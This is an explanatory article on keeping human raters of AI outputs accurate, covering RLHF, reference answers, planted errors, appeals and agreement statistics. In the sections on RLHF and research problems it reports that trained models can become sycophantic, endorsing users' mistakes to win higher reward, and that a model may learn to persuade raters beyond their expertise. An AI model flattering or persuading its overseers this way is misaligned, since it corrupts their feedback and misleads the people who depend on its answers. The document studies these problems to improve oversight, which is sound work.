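# Keeping human raters of AI outputs accurate with feedback and periodic checks against known answers

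## What raters of AI outputs do and how their judgements go wrong

Companies that build AI models pay people to judge what the models produce. These raters, often called annotators or labellers in the literature, read a language model's answer or review an AI agent's steps, then record a verdict. Developers use the verdicts to train new models and to decide which of two models is better, so a mistake that many raters share can affect both a model and the test of that model. The main remedies are training before the work begins, feedback during it, and occasional comparison with reference answers, which are judgements established by a better method than the rater's own opinion. These remedies come as much from essay marking and the clinical coding of symptoms, where examiners and clinicians face a similar difficulty, as from computing. A rater's accuracy is how often, or how closely, their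 judgements match the reference answers.

### The rating task and its uses

A rater usually sees a user's request and one or two model outputs, with written instructions, and returns a score, a label or a choice between the outputs. In *Human Feedback is not Gold Standard*, Hosking, Blunsom and Bartolo (2023) had one group of online workers score each output from 1 to 5 for overall quality, using whatever criteria they thought important. Another group gave the same outputs yes-or-no labels for ten kinds of error, such as a false statement, a repetition or a refusal of a reasonable request. Some platforms also ask how confident the rater is. In *Towards Human-AI Complementarity for AI Safety*, Shi, Christ and colleagues (2026) had raters answer one item at a time and rate their confidence on a five-point scale.

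Commercial work can be messier and more hurried. In one task for Bard, an early Google chatbot, workers were given a user's question, the model's response and a few AI-generated target sentences with their sources. They sometimes had as little as three minutes for it, according to Popular Science's *Google’s AI contractors say they are underpaid, overworked, and ‘scared’*. A rater of Google's later Gemini models told the Guardian that her time limit per task had fallen from 30 minutes to 15, as quoted in casilli.fr's *The Guardian Did the Right Thing (and I’m Even Mentioned in It)* (2025). In those 15 minutes she had to read, fact-check and rate responses of about 500 words, sometimes more.

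The best-known use of such judgements is reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). *Rater State Bias in RLHF Preference Data* (Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk, 2026) describes it in three stages. Developers first fine-tune a language model on curated pairs of prompts and responses. Raters then compare outputs for the same prompt, and the developers fit a reward model to those comparisons so that it can score any response. Finally, the developers adjust the language model to produce responses that score higher, with a penalty for moving too far from its starting point. In this last stage the reward model replaces the raters and scores responses that none of them has seen.

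Other ratings are not used directly in training. Futurism's *AI Grunt Work* quotes a Google spokesperson, via the Guardian, as saying that the company's quality raters help it measure how well its systems work but do not directly affect its algorithms or models. Errors in these ratings mislead the people who compare the systems.

### How a wrong judgement reaches a model

Suppose a user asks who won the Nobel Prize for penicillin. Answer A states, in three confident, well-written paragraphs, that Alexander Fleming won it alone in 1945. Answer B is short and a little clumsy, but correctly names Howard Florey and Ernst Chain as sharing it with him. A rater with a few minutes and no special knowledge of medical history notices nothing wrong with A and chooses it.

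There is decent evidence that raters miss more errors when an answer is fluent or assertive. *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) lists fluent wrong answers among the common sources of error in preference data. Hosking and colleagues used instructions hidden from the raters to make models write either assertively or cautiously, then compared the raters' error labels with their own careful annotation of a subset of the outputs. The raters missed factual errors in general, and missed more of them when the text was assertive. The researchers' own labels are an imperfect standard, but *Plausibility as Failure* (2025) also reports that evaluators recognised fewer errors as answers became more plausible and fluent.

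The rest is mostly arithmetic. Reward models commonly rest on the Bradley-Terry model, which ties the probability that raters prefer answer $y$ to answer $y'$, for a prompt $x$, to the difference between two scores:

$$P(y \succ y' \mid x) = \sigma\big(r(x,y) - r(x,y')\big), \qquad \sigma(t) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-t}}.$$

If 70 per cent of raters choose the answer with the false claim, its fitted score must be higher than the other answer's by $\ln(0.7/0.3)$, about 0.85. Training then makes the language model more likely to give high-scoring answers. *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy* (Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia, 2026) analyses an idealised version of this training, in which the trained model gives response $y$ to prompt $x$ with probability proportional to $\pi_{\text{base}}(y \mid x)\,e^{\beta r(x,y)}$. Here $\pi_{\text{base}}$ is the model before this stage, $r$ is the fitted score, and $\beta$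 sets how strongly training favours high scores. If these are the only two possible answers and they start out equally likely, the model trained with $\beta = 1$ gives the false one 70 per cent of the time, matching the raters. Higher values of $\beta$ amplify the raters' preference, raising the share to about 84 per cent with $\beta = 2$ and about 97 per cent with $\beta = 4$.

A reward model generalises from many comparisons, and from ones like the Fleming example it can learn that confident, fluent prose scores well. Shapira and colleagues tested public reward models for a related fault, giving higher scores to answers that agree with a user's mistake. For each prompt they generated 64 answers that endorsed the mistake and 64 that corrected it. The endorsing answers had the higher average score on roughly 30 to 40 per cent of prompts. They then drew several answers from a language model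 and kept the one with the top score. As they drew more answers, endorsement became more common on the prompts where endorsing answers had the higher average score, and less common on the rest. The experiment started from finished reward models, so it cannot trace the fault to particular raters. The link to biased comparisons comes from a mathematical result about an idealised reward model with unlimited data.

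### Errors that average out and errors that do not

Asking more raters the Nobel question would have fixed the error if it had been random. Random errors, such as misclicks, lapses of attention and arbitrary choices between two close answers, have no consistent direction. *A Methodological Guide on Using Large Language Models for Reproducible Text Annotation* (2026) defines systematic error as a consistent and predictable departure from the intended meaning of the measure.

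Adding raters reduces the effect of random errors but can amplify a shared bias. If each rater independently picks the right answer with probability 0.7, a majority of three is right 78 per cent of the time and a majority of eleven 92 per cent. If the false answer is more attractive, so that each rater is right with probability 0.4, a majority of three is right 35 per cent of the time and a majority of eleven only 25 per cent, so hiring more people makes the label worse. Agreement statistics don't reveal this problem, because raters misled by the same prose will agree with one another. In a reward model, random errors shrink the gap between two scores without changing which is higher, whereas a shared bias can reverse their order.

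Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk hypothesise that an error can survive averaging even when raters don't influence one another. If many raters work under conditions that push their judgements in the same direction, such as sustained stress or exposure to distressing material, the average will still contain that bias, even if the judgements are statistically independent. They have a plan for testing this but no data yet.

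It is hard to say how much of real rater error is systematic. Shi and colleagues gave 416 raters 3,957 safety-related items with reference answers. The most common answer among three unassisted raters was right on 62.5 per cent of items, against 65.3 per cent for an AI model, Claude Sonnet. They had deliberately chosen tasks on which models do badly, so these figures are not a guide to ordinary rating work. On the items that Sonnet got wrong, the raters were right only 36.7 per cent of the time, and this fell to 20.6 per cent when raters first saw candidate answers from Sonnet. The comparison was observational, which weakens it, but the size of the drop suggests that a shared source of advice can lead all the raters of an item to make the same mistake.

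### Skill, effort and standard

A rater may choose a wrong answer because they cannot tell that it is wrong. This is a lack of skill, and it calls for teaching, better tools or a different rater. *Skywork-Reward-V2* (2025), which describes how a large preference dataset was made, offers some evidence that tools help. People who labelled without a language model to help with facts and domain knowledge matched the project's human-verified labels less often than a process that combined people and a model, particularly on objective tasks.

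Or perhaps the rater could have looked the prize up and did not bother. Teaching the rater about the history of penicillin would not help in that case, because the problem is a lack of effort. Pay, workload and the knowledge that somebody checks are more likely to matter. Hosking and colleagues included a test of attention in which one of the two responses belonged to a different prompt. Raters marked the misplaced response down more than 97 per cent of the time, so few of them can have been clicking at random, yet they missed factual errors. Lack of effort could still explain those misses, because a rater can spot a response to the wrong question at a glance but has to search to check a claim.

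The rater may also have noticed the error and let it pass. Suppose the instructions cap any answer containing a false claim at 2 out of 5, but the rater considers a wrong attribution a minor flaw and gives a 4. This rater is knowledgeable and careful, but their standard has shifted. Severity is a general tendency to judge more harshly or more leniently than the reference, and drift is a change over time in how a rater judges items of the same quality. The remedy is rater calibration, which means bringing the rater's judgements back into line with reference answers, for instance by going over examples that already have scores. The effect of a shifted standard depends on the form of the task. A rater who takes a point off everything will distort scores but not choices between two answers, because the point comes off both. Both kinds of judgement will be distorted if the rater has come to give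 polish more weight than truth.

Deadlines make it harder to tell why a rater missed an error. The Gemini rater who had 15 minutes instead of 30 might have had the skill and the will to check a claim, but not the time. This looks like carelessness from the outside, but neither training nor sanctions would fix it.

A single wrong judgement does not reveal its cause, but a pattern of them might. If a rater lacks a skill, errors should cluster on one kind of item and recur when the rater judges the same items again. Careless errors should appear on easy items too, and on different items the second time. If a rater has become more severe or more lenient, the scores should shift down or up while the ranking of answers stays mostly the same. These signs can mislead. For example, a rater who saves effort by always choosing the longer answer will be perfectly consistent, and so will appear to lack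 skill.

### Where there is a right answer to miss

Everything so far assumes that an output has a quality that somebody could in principle know. *Cognitive Science*, part of the research agenda of the UK AI Security Institute, a government research body, states this assumption openly. The quality may not be visible at once, but an output's consequences, for example, may be unambiguously good or bad. The assumption holds for the Nobel question and for code that either runs or fails. It can hold even where raters cannot be relied on to judge the quality. *Automated alignment is harder than you think* (2026) argues that human approval does not indicate correctness for some open-ended research tasks, which still assumes that work on those tasks can be correct or incorrect.

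Feedback cannot make raters more "accurate" on matters of taste. In an example from *Deep Reinforcement Learning*, one user wants a detailed answer and another finds the same answer verbose, and neither preference is the correct one. Contested values are harder to handle, because disagreements about values and misunderstandings look alike in the data. In *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences*, Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues (2026) argue that disagreement is mainly random error only when raters share an understanding of what they are judging, hold stable views on it, and use an interface that captures those views without distortion. They think many RLHF tasks meet these conditions, particularly where one response is clearly better. But "helpful" may mean informative to one rater, emotionally supportive to another and actionable to a third. Each rater can be consistent over time, so a consistency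 test will not reveal the difference.

Some raters have no view and answer only because the form requires it. When Ghafouri and colleagues filtered out the most inconsistent raters, the majority verdict on harm flipped for 18.6 per cent of prompts. The verdict can therefore depend on whose answers are counted, although the flip alone does not show which majority was right. *Align AI to Our Aspirations, Not Our Flaws* (2026) criticises standard RLHF for largely treating disagreement as noise to average away.

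An organisation can still measure raters on contested matters if it writes a policy and tests only whether they apply it. Accuracy then means applying the policy correctly. Comparing raters' judgements with answers based on the policy cannot show whether the policy itself is good.

### Systematic human error as a research problem

For outputs that do have a knowable quality, UK AISI treats rater error as a fault in the training signal. The causes it lists include limited attention, cognitive biases, reasoning flaws, idiosyncratic prior beliefs and moral blind spots. This is harder than the Nobel example because UK AISI assumes that the model knows more about the task than the raters do. Other AI systems may assist the raters, but they are also less expert than the model being trained. The institute calls this a mechanism design problem, meaning the aim is to design a procedure in which fallible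 judges still produce a good result.

The agenda's example questions include whether to give more weight to confident raters, whether to pool judgements or let raters discuss them first, and whether giving raters extra time for reflection is worth collecting fewer ratings. Another is whether people can tell which of two copies of a strong model is right when one criticises the other's argument. The examples don't include teaching raters with feedback against known answers. However, the agenda proposes giving less weight to raters whose confidence is a poor guide to whether they are right, and identifying those raters requires items with known answers.

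In 2026 Voudouris, Roberts-Gaal and colleagues, in *AI alignment is a human problem*, named five bottlenecks in human supervision:

- judgement that is biased and shifts with the context
- values that differ from person to person and are in dispute
- limits on how much people can attend to and get through
- difficulty in working out what would have happened otherwise (counterfactual reasoning)
- checking that can go no further than the supervisor's own expertise

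Training and checks help with some of these problems more than others. They are most likely to help with biased judgement, at least where reference answers exist to expose the bias. *The Cognitive Science of AI Alignment*, a workshop proposal by Voudouris, Roberts-Gaal and colleagues, mentions several biases familiar from psychology: irrelevant alternatives shift a choice, numbers anchor an estimate, and people tend to stop at the first answer that seems good enough. Checks may also keep raters attentive, but they cannot give them more time. Where values are contested, checks can only enforce a policy. Limited expertise is the hardest of the five problems to address, because an organisation that cannot establish the right answer has nothing to check its raters against, and a model may meanwhile learn to persuade them.

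### The cycle of training and checking

Where reference answers do exist, the organisation follows a cycle. It first trains raters on examples with known answers, then mixes test items that have reference answers into their ordinary work. The Nobel question could be one of these. The organisation compares the rater's judgement with the reference answer and tells the rater the result. It may say only whether the judgement was right or wrong, which is outcome feedback, or it may add that Florey and Chain shared the prize and that a confident tone is not evidence, which is explanatory feedback. If the rater stays accurate over many test items, the organisation reduces the checks, because each one takes time the rater could have spent on an output nobody has judged yet. It checks again some time after the feedback has stopped, because most of a rater's judgements are never compared with a reference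 answer, and the earlier results are a guide to those only if the rater's accuracy does not depend on being corrected.

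## Where the reference answers come from

The Nobel question is an easy test item to prepare because anyone can look up who shared the 1945 prize. Most of what raters judge is harder to verify. An organisation can get a reference answer by running a test, taking a measurement, waiting for an outcome, asking experts or planting an error itself, and each method tends to fail in a different way.

### Tests, measurements and outcomes

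Reference answers are easiest to get for code. Once somebody has written the tests, checking another program takes almost no effort, and software can also check every step of a formal proof. The usual problem is that the tests cover less than the rater has to judge. *LLM Critics Help Catch LLM Bugs* (McAleese, Pokorny and colleagues, 2024), a study from OpenAI, gives an example in which a user wants a function that opens files only inside one directory. ChatGPT's solution checks whether the file's path begins with that directory's name. It would pass a simple test, but an attacker could get around it with a similarly named directory. Automatic checks can also reject good work. *Fantastic Bugs and Where to Find Them in AI Benchmarks* (2025) gives the example of a grader that accepts "4" and marks "4.00" wrong.

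Measurement alone can answer some questions. A word counter shows whether an answer keeps to a 200-word limit, and a timer shows which of two programs is faster. These measurements are easy to make and consistent, but they may only capture something related to what matters, since a short answer isn't necessarily concise. Experiments on motor skills have unusually good reference answers of this kind, because a sensor can record how far a movement missed its target. This is one reason to be careful about applying their results to raters of prose.

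For forecasts and plans, the organisation may have to wait for the outcome before it has a reference answer. In *The Ideation–Execution Gap* (2025), 43 researchers carried out research ideas written by experts or by a language model, and reviewers scored the ideas before and after. According to *Modeling Authentic Research Trajectories* (2026), the AI-written ideas lost their early lead in effectiveness, with their average score falling from 6.00 to 4.13 while the human-written ideas' score fell only from 4.83 to 4.78. The later scores were better informed but still opinions, and they depended partly on how well each researcher did the work. A single outcome can also make a good forecast look bad, because an event with an 80 per cent chance fails to happen one time in five.

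### Expert adjudication

Most prose can't be checked automatically, so someone has to read it slowly and judge whether it is correct. Abraham, Alonso and colleagues (2014), in *How Many Workers to Ask?*, describe test items made by hired experts as expensive, slow to produce and error-prone. They proposed starting with a small expert set and adding answers from the more reliable crowd workers, asking more workers when a question proved hard. They treat the most probable answer as the correct one, so a fluent but false answer that most workers choose becomes the reference answer.

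Screening crowd workers may not be enough to ensure correct annotations. *LLMs as Span Annotators* (2025) reports that only 45.3 per cent of 108 re-examined annotations were correct, although the crowd workers who made them had passed a qualification task.

Specialists know more, but they are scarce. Huang, Ribeiro and colleagues (2026), in *DeepFact*, studied factual claims in long research reports written by AI agents, where one difficult claim can take hours to check. In a pilot, a second annotator from a slightly different speciality often deferred to the first, which can raise agreement without raising accuracy. *The Challenge of Variable Effort Crowdsourcing and How Visible Gold Can Help* (2021) mentions that experts can save time by validating selected answers after workers have given them, instead of preparing every reference answer in advance.

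### Planted errors

Inserting a known error into an output is often easier than finding the errors already in it. In 2024, OpenAI had contractors insert subtle bugs into code that ChatGPT had written and record an explanation of each bug as if they had caught it in a code review. OpenAI also gave them access to an AI critic and asked them to confirm that it missed the bug in at least one of three attempts. The rule made the bugs noticeably subtler, even though OpenAI didn't strictly enforce it.

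Contractors from the pool that OpenAI used to train ChatGPT then reviewed altered code. They reported a median of five years' experience with Python and spent a median of about fifty minutes on each example, but they caught substantially fewer of the inserted bugs than either ChatGPT or CriticGPT, a model that OpenAI had trained to write critiques. The inserted bugs also made it easier to compare critiques of the same code. Contractors agreed with one another more when they had a description of a known bug.

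Most later work of this kind has tested AI reviewers of scientific papers. *FLAWS* (2025) used models to insert the errors, then filtered out invalid and easy ones, which left 39 per cent of Gemini 2.5 Pro's errors and only 7 per cent of GPT-5's. For *Benchmarking Agentic Review Systems* (2026), Nguyen, Hao and colleagues planted errors in papers from eight fields, and the best system caught 71.6 per cent of the errors. For *How Well Does AI Peer Review Work?* (2026), Litvak planted 100 errors in ten psychology papers. His first set was too easy, so he made harder ones by deleting necessary information as well as altering text. All seven errors that no system caught were deletions. He did not check all 100 by hand, so a few of his reference answers may be wrong.

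Planted errors also need sound items beside them, because a reviewer who objects to everything will catch every error. *Auditing AI peer reviewers* (2026) includes one clean copy of each paper and three altered ones. But the original paper may have flaws of its own, and a reviewer who finds one in the clean copy will appear to have raised a false alarm. In *To Err Is Human* (2025), the researchers planted 90 mistakes in papers that members of their team had co-written, so they at least knew the originals well.

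The method can also measure how much people rely on AI advice. *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI in clinical reasoning, describes an experiment by Dratsch and colleagues in which 27 radiologists read mammograms with suggestions from a supposed AI system. The suggestions were wrong for 12 of the last 40 images. When the suggestion was wrong, the share of correct readings fell from 79.7 to 19.8 per cent among inexperienced readers and from 82.3 to 45.5 per cent among very experienced readers.

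None of these scores estimates how many natural errors a person misses. McAleese and colleagues found that inserted bugs were harder to spot, and more severe on average, than bugs that raters had caught in ordinary work. But the ordinary bugs are a skewed sample too, because they include only the ones somebody caught.

### When the reference is wrong

*HLE-Verified* (2026) re-examined Humanity's Last Exam, a set of very hard questions for testing AI models. It confirmed 668 items, revised 1,143 and left 689 as uncertain. The revisions corrected questions as well as answers, and raised models' measured accuracy by an average of 7 to 10 points overall and 30 to 40 points on the items with errors in the question or answer. Reference answers for ordinary rating work may be more or less accurate than the exam's original ones, but there is little reason to assume they are perfect.

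Suppose 5 of 100 reference answers are wrong. A rater who judges every item correctly will disagree with those five and score 95 per cent, so an organisation that dismisses anyone below 96 per cent would dismiss this rater.

The effect on feedback is worse. Take a choice between two answers, let $a$ be the rater's true accuracy and $e$ the share of wrong references, and assume that the rater's mistakes and the reference's mistakes are independent. The rater's measured score is then

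$$a(1-e) + (1-a)e,$$

and the share of the rater's corrections that are false is

$$\frac{ae}{ae + (1-a)(1-e)}.$$

With 5 per cent of references wrong, this gives:

| True accuracy | Measured score | Corrections that are false |
|---|---|---|
| 70% | 68% | 11% |
| 80% | 77% | 17% |
| 90% | 86% | 32% |
| 100% | 95% | 100% |

An error rate in the reference answers that hardly matters for a beginner can make feedback harmful for an expert. A rater who is always right would be corrected only when the reference answer is wrong.

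How much harm wrong references do depends on whether they have a pattern. Five unrelated errors teach the rater little except to distrust the feedback. But if the experts who set the references were swayed by fluent prose each time, for example when crediting Fleming alone, the rater can learn to prefer the confident answer and carry that habit into ordinary work. Raters' errors may also no longer be independent of the experts' errors. A second rater with the same weakness as the experts will agree with all 100 references and score 100 per cent, ahead of the rater who was right every time.

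### Letting disagreement reopen the answer

Huang and colleagues treat a reference answer as something that later evidence can overturn. They designed their procedure, audit-then-score, for testing AI fact-checkers. It has four steps:

1. Experts label each claim as supported, inconclusive or contradictory. These labels are the first version of the reference answers.
2. An AI fact-checker, the challenger, judges the same claims. Wherever it disagrees with the reference, it submits its own verdict with evidence.
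3. An auditor, who may be an expert or a trusted AI system, compares the challenger's reasons with the reasons on record and accepts the change only if the new ones are stronger.
4. The accepted changes produce a new version of the reference answers, and only then does the challenger receive a score.

To see whether the references improved, the researchers hid claims with known answers among the ordinary ones, at a rate of one in four. Most were real sentences with a planted error. In one, they swapped the findings of two papers, and in another they changed one resistance gene per 1,000 bacterial cells to one per 300. The experts were PhD students judging reports on their own research questions, and their full pay depended on passing the hidden checks. Working alone, they were right on 60.8 per cent of the hidden claims. They then audited three increasingly strong AI fact-checkers, and their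 accuracy rose to 80.4, 85.3 and 90.9 per cent. About a month later, the researchers revealed how they had made the hidden claims, and the experts confirmed 99.3 per cent of the intended answers.

Experts spent more than 400 hours on the dataset's 944 claims, mostly at the start. On the test portion, the first labelling took 65.5 per cent of their time and the three audits took the rest. They reviewed 621 claims in the first round and 182 in the last. Auditing a random three-quarters of the disputes would have given an accuracy of 89.5 per cent, close to the actual final figure, but auditing a quarter would have given only 76.2 per cent.

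The improvement has more than one possible cause. The experts saw the same claims several times, with better assistance each time, and no comparison group looked again unaided. McAleese and colleagues offer some evidence that the specific challenge matters. When CriticGPT found a problem in an answer that one rater had called flawless, reviewers who saw the critique agreed in 24 per cent of cases that the problem substantially lowered the rating. In a separate check without critiques, a second rater marked "flawless" answers down similarly only 6 per cent of the time. The two groups of answers differed, so the comparison is rough.

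Audit-then-score misses errors that the expert and the model share, because an answer is disputed only when the two disagree. In Huang and colleagues' breakdown of the hidden claims, both were wrong on 11.2 per cent, and the expert stayed wrong on those claims.

### What an appeal changes

For human raters, the equivalent is a right of appeal. The rater submits a reason for disagreeing, and an auditor who did not set the reference answer compares it with the reason recorded for that answer. If the appeal succeeds, the organisation corrects the reference, rescores everyone who judged the item and withdraws the false feedback. In the example above, the perfect rater would appeal five times and, if the auditors ruled correctly, finish on 100 per cent. Rescoring would also lower the rater who shared the experts' weakness from 100 to 95 per cent.

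Reviewing appeals takes expert time. The rater with 90 per cent accuracy disagrees with about 14 references in 100, and only four or five of those appeals should succeed. Reviewers also need a written reason for every reference answer. Huang and colleagues examined 29 disputes between their fact-checker and SciFact, an older set of scientific claims. SciFact stores evidence with its labels, so they could see that the evidence did not support the label in 12 of the disputes. Two other datasets had no stored reasons, which made their disputes much harder to resolve.

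Some raters will accept a wrong correction rather than argue, so it makes sense to reopen suspicious items automatically. *Beyond Accuracy* (2026), a study of statistical reasoning in language models, had a person review the answer key for any question where at most one model gave the keyed answer. The reviews found two wrong keys in a high-school exam with 25 multiple-choice questions, and none in the other two exams. Many of the remaining flagged questions were just hard, so near-total disagreement with a key is a reason to review it but doesn't justify changing it.

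### Whether there is one right answer

Appeals assume that one side is right, but *Validating LLM-as-a-Judge Systems in the Absence of Gold Labels* (2025) argues that many rating items have no single correct label. Its evidence is about AI judges. Collapsing several human ratings into one label per item can lead evaluators to pick a judge that performs up to 34 per cent worse than one picked by other methods. Checking human raters against such labels would penalise them for defensible minority views.

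In earlier work on image and text datasets, *Pervasive Label Errors in Test Sets Destabilize Machine Learning Benchmarks* (2021), five workers re-judged each suspected error. Replacing the label would clearly fix some items, but not those where a majority thought that both candidate labels applied or that neither did, or where there was no majority.

When experts disagree, an organisation can use the distribution of their judgements as the reference. If seven of ten experts prefer answer A and three prefer B, the organisation records 70 to 30 and counts neither choice as an error. Giving raters credit equal to the share of experts who agree with them would push them towards the majority, because someone who always picks A earns 0.7 on such items, while someone who picks A 70 per cent of the time, as the experts do, earns an average of 0.58. Asking raters to estimate the split avoids this,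 but estimating is a different task from choosing. Ten experts also give only a rough figure for the split, since the standard error on a true share of 70 per cent is about 14 points.

The other reply is to confine the reference to the factual part of the task. Huang and colleagues used a separate label for sentences with nothing to verify, such as opinions, headings and research questions. A test item on the Nobel answers could likewise cover only whether each one names all three winners, not which is better written. This seems the better basis for corrective feedback, since telling a rater that Florey and Chain shared the prize is much fairer than telling them they preferred the wrong style. The distribution is more useful for noticing that a rater's preferences have moved away from the experts' over many items, which factual test items would miss.

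## Measuring agreement, accuracy and confidence

Inter-rater reliability is how far different raters agree, whether or not they are right. One way to measure it is to have two people judge the same outputs and count how often they agree. This requires no reference answers, which take time and money to make.

Suppose two raters each mark the same 100 outputs as pass or fail. They both pass 85, both fail 5, and disagree on the other 10, with each rater passing five that the other fails. Their agreement is 90 per cent. Now suppose that 15 of the 85 outputs they both passed are faulty, and that they were right to fail the 5. Both raters were then right on 75 outputs, and exactly one was right on each of the 10 they disagreed on, so their average accuracy is 80 per cent. Nothing calculated from the verdicts alone can reveal the 15 errors, because the verdicts would be the same if all 85 outputs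 were sound.

### Agreement beyond chance

Some agreement is luck. Each rater in the example passes 90 outputs. If they handed out verdicts at random in those proportions, both would pass an output 81 per cent of the time and both would fail it 1 per cent of the time, giving 82 per cent agreement. Cohen's kappa compares the observed agreement $p_o$ with this chance agreement $p_e$:

$$\kappa = \frac{p_o - p_e}{1 - p_e} = \frac{0.90 - 0.82}{1 - 0.82} = 0.44.$$

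A kappa of 1 is perfect agreement, 0 is what chance would produce, and a negative value is worse than chance.

Kappa drops when one category is rare. If the raters had both passed 45 outputs, both failed 45 and split on 10, kappa would have been 0.80 with the same 90 per cent agreement. This effect is called the kappa paradox, and it can be extreme in small samples. *From Judgments to Issues* (2026), a study of extracting legal reasoning from court judgments, reports a kappa of −0.11 for one quality score despite exact agreement on 78.6 per cent of cases. *High Agreement and High Prevalence* recommends another coefficient, Gwet's AC1, when one outcome makes up more than about 60 per cent of the total. For two categories, AC1 puts chance agreement at $2\pi(1-\pi)$, where $\pi$ is the average share of outputs passed. That is 0.18 in the first example, so AC1 is 0.88.

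The higher figure isn't necessarily better. The raters' job is to find faults, which are rare in the example. Of the 15 outputs that at least one rater failed, both failed only five. A kappa of 0.44 is a reasonable warning of this disagreement, which is easy to miss from an AC1 of 0.88. The four counts are more informative than either figure.

### More raters and finer scales

Cohen's kappa is for two raters who judge the same items. Krippendorff's alpha can handle more raters, missing judgements and several kinds of scale, which makes it suitable for crowdsourced work, as *Can We Hide Machines in the Crowd?* (2025) points out. It is

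$$\alpha = 1 - \frac{D_o}{D_e},$$

where $D_o$ is the average disagreement between ratings of the same output and $D_e$ is the average disagreement between any two ratings from the whole pool. For labels, a disagreement counts as 1 and a match as 0. For scores, it is usually the squared difference. The pass-fail example has $D_o = 0.10$ and $D_e = 0.18$, so alpha is 0.45, almost the same as kappa.

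The intraclass correlation (ICC) is for numerical scores. The version in *Robust Permutation Test of Intraclass Correlation Coefficient for Assessing Agreement* treats rater $j$'s score for output $i$ as the sum of an overall mean, an effect of the output, an effect of the rater and leftover error:

$$x_{ij} = \mu + s_i + r_j + e_{ij}, \qquad \text{ICC}(2,1) = \frac{\sigma_s^2}{\sigma_s^2 + \sigma_r^2 + \sigma_e^2}.$$

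The ICC is the share of the variance in scores that comes from differences between outputs. The rater effect $r_j$ measures a rater's severity and is negative for harsh raters. Some analysts leave the rater variance $\sigma_r^2$ out of the denominator, which gives a measure of consistency instead of absolute agreement.

A constant difference in severity affects these statistics very differently. Suppose one rater gives four outputs scores of 5, 4, 3 and 2, and another gives the same outputs 4, 3, 2 and 1:

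| Statistic | Value |
|---|---|
| Cohen's kappa, counting only exact matches | −0.23 |
| Krippendorff's alpha, using squared differences | 0.71 |
| ICC, absolute agreement | 0.77 |
| ICC, consistency | 1.00 |

The right choice depends on how the organisation will use the scores. *Inter-rater agreement in trait judgements from faces* points out that consistency is enough for ranking, but a fixed cut-off requires absolute agreement. These two raters would pick the same best output. But if a developer discarded everything below 3, it would remove one output using the first rater's scores and two using the second's.

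Alpha and the ICC also fall when the outputs are all alike, because there is little real variation for raters to agree about. In *How LLMs Respond to Escalating Delusions* (2026), four raters scored how far AI models recognised a user's delusions. Alpha was slightly negative for the four models that never got past the lowest stage, although the raters agreed more about those models than about any others.

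The meaning of an ICC also depends on whether it describes one rater or the average of several, because the average can be reliable even when individual raters are not. *Distinct Profiles of Run-to-Run Score Reliability and Expert-Panel Alignment* (2025) reports 15 experts' ratings of simulated AI counselling. On one scale, the ICC was 0.20 for a single expert and 0.79 for the average of 15. Only eight to ten experts rated each transcript, so the 0.79 describes a larger panel than any transcript had.

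### How far raters of AI outputs agree

Agreement between raters in recent papers ranges from little better than chance to fairly good. People choosing the better of two responses in *TaP* (2025) agreed nearly 80 per cent of the time on 300 samples. Pairs of raters judging the persuasiveness of arguments in *STATe-of-Thoughts* (2026) agreed only 56 per cent of the time, with an alpha of 0.12. *Can the Environment Speak for Itself?* (2026) falls in between, with an alpha of 0.59 among three raters comparing 400 pairs of dementia-care dialogues. By a common convention, an alpha below 0.67 is too low to support conclusions.

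Raw percentage agreement overstates how consistent raters are, because some agreement happens by chance. With two equally common options, 80 per cent agreement is equivalent to a kappa (agreement corrected for chance) of 0.60. *Measurement Without Validity* (2026), a survey of how AI evaluations report reliability, criticises an influential study by Ouyang and colleagues for reporting 72 to 77 per cent agreement among its contractors without correcting for chance.

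Expertise does not guarantee agreement. In *Expert Evaluation and the Limits of Human Feedback in Mental Health*, Jafari, Rust and colleagues (2026) had three psychiatrists score 360 AI responses to invented mental-health messages on eight five-point scales. Although the psychiatrists first spent 90 minutes going over the scales and discussing practice ratings, their single-rater intraclass correlations (ICCs) still ranged from 0.09 to 0.30. They disagreed more about responses on suicide, where scores differed from the group's average by 0.60 points, than about responses on ADHD, where the difference was 0.46 points.

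The lowest ICC was for "boundaries", meaning how clearly a response stated the AI's limits. One psychiatrist gave 92 per cent of the responses a 2 and later explained reserving high scores for responses that reminded users they were talking to an AI and not a professional. Another was satisfied if the response did not claim to be therapy and suggested professional help. Alpha on this scale was −0.20. Jafari and colleagues interpret this as one rater scoring high where others scored low, but alpha can be negative just because one rater is stricter than another. If one rater gave every response a 4 and another gave every response a 2, alpha would be about −1.

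The interviews support the paper's broader argument that the psychiatrists disagreed about what makes a good response. When one rater gives a 2 and another a 4, the average is a 3, which neither would defend. An organisation could settle this particular dispute with a written rule on whether a response must say that it comes from an AI.

Raters can also agree with themselves and still be wrong. In *Nationwide validation of the CLEO tool*, Berger, van der Linde and colleagues (2026) asked German hospital pharmacists to judge the same cases twice, at least two weeks apart. The pharmacists' self-agreement was good, with ICCs of 0.63 to 0.74, but alpha between pharmacists was below 0.67 on every scale, so they cannot all have been right.

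### Missed faults and false alarms

Once an organisation has reference answers, it can measure accuracy directly, and correcting for chance becomes irrelevant, as *Balanced Accuracy* (2025) argues. But a single accuracy figure can mislead, because a rater who passes everything is 90 per cent accurate if one output in ten is faulty.

Signal detection theory, which comes from research on perception, uses two rates instead. Here the hit rate $H$ is the share of faulty outputs that the rater fails, and the false-alarm rate $F$ is the share of sound outputs that the rater fails. The theory assumes that each output gives the rater some amount of evidence of a fault, and that the rater fails it when the evidence passes a threshold. Sensitivity, $d'$, is how far apart faulty and sound outputs are in the rater's evidence, measured in units of its spread. The criterion, $c$, is where the rater puts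 the threshold. *Sensitivity or Criterion?* (2026) gives the standard formulas, in which $z$ is the inverse of the normal distribution function:

$$d' = z(H) - z(F), \qquad c = -\tfrac{1}{2}\big(z(H) + z(F)\big).$$

With faults as the signal, a positive $c$ means that the rater is reluctant to fail an output, and so is lenient. Take two raters with equal sensitivity:

| | Strict rater | Lenient rater |
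|---|---|---|
| Faulty outputs failed ($H$) | 90% | 70% |
| Sound outputs failed ($F$) | 30% | 10% |
| Sensitivity ($d'$) | 1.81 | 1.81 |
| Criterion ($c$) | −0.38 | 0.38 |
| Accuracy if half the outputs are faulty | 80% | 80% |
| Accuracy if one in ten is faulty | 72% | 88% |

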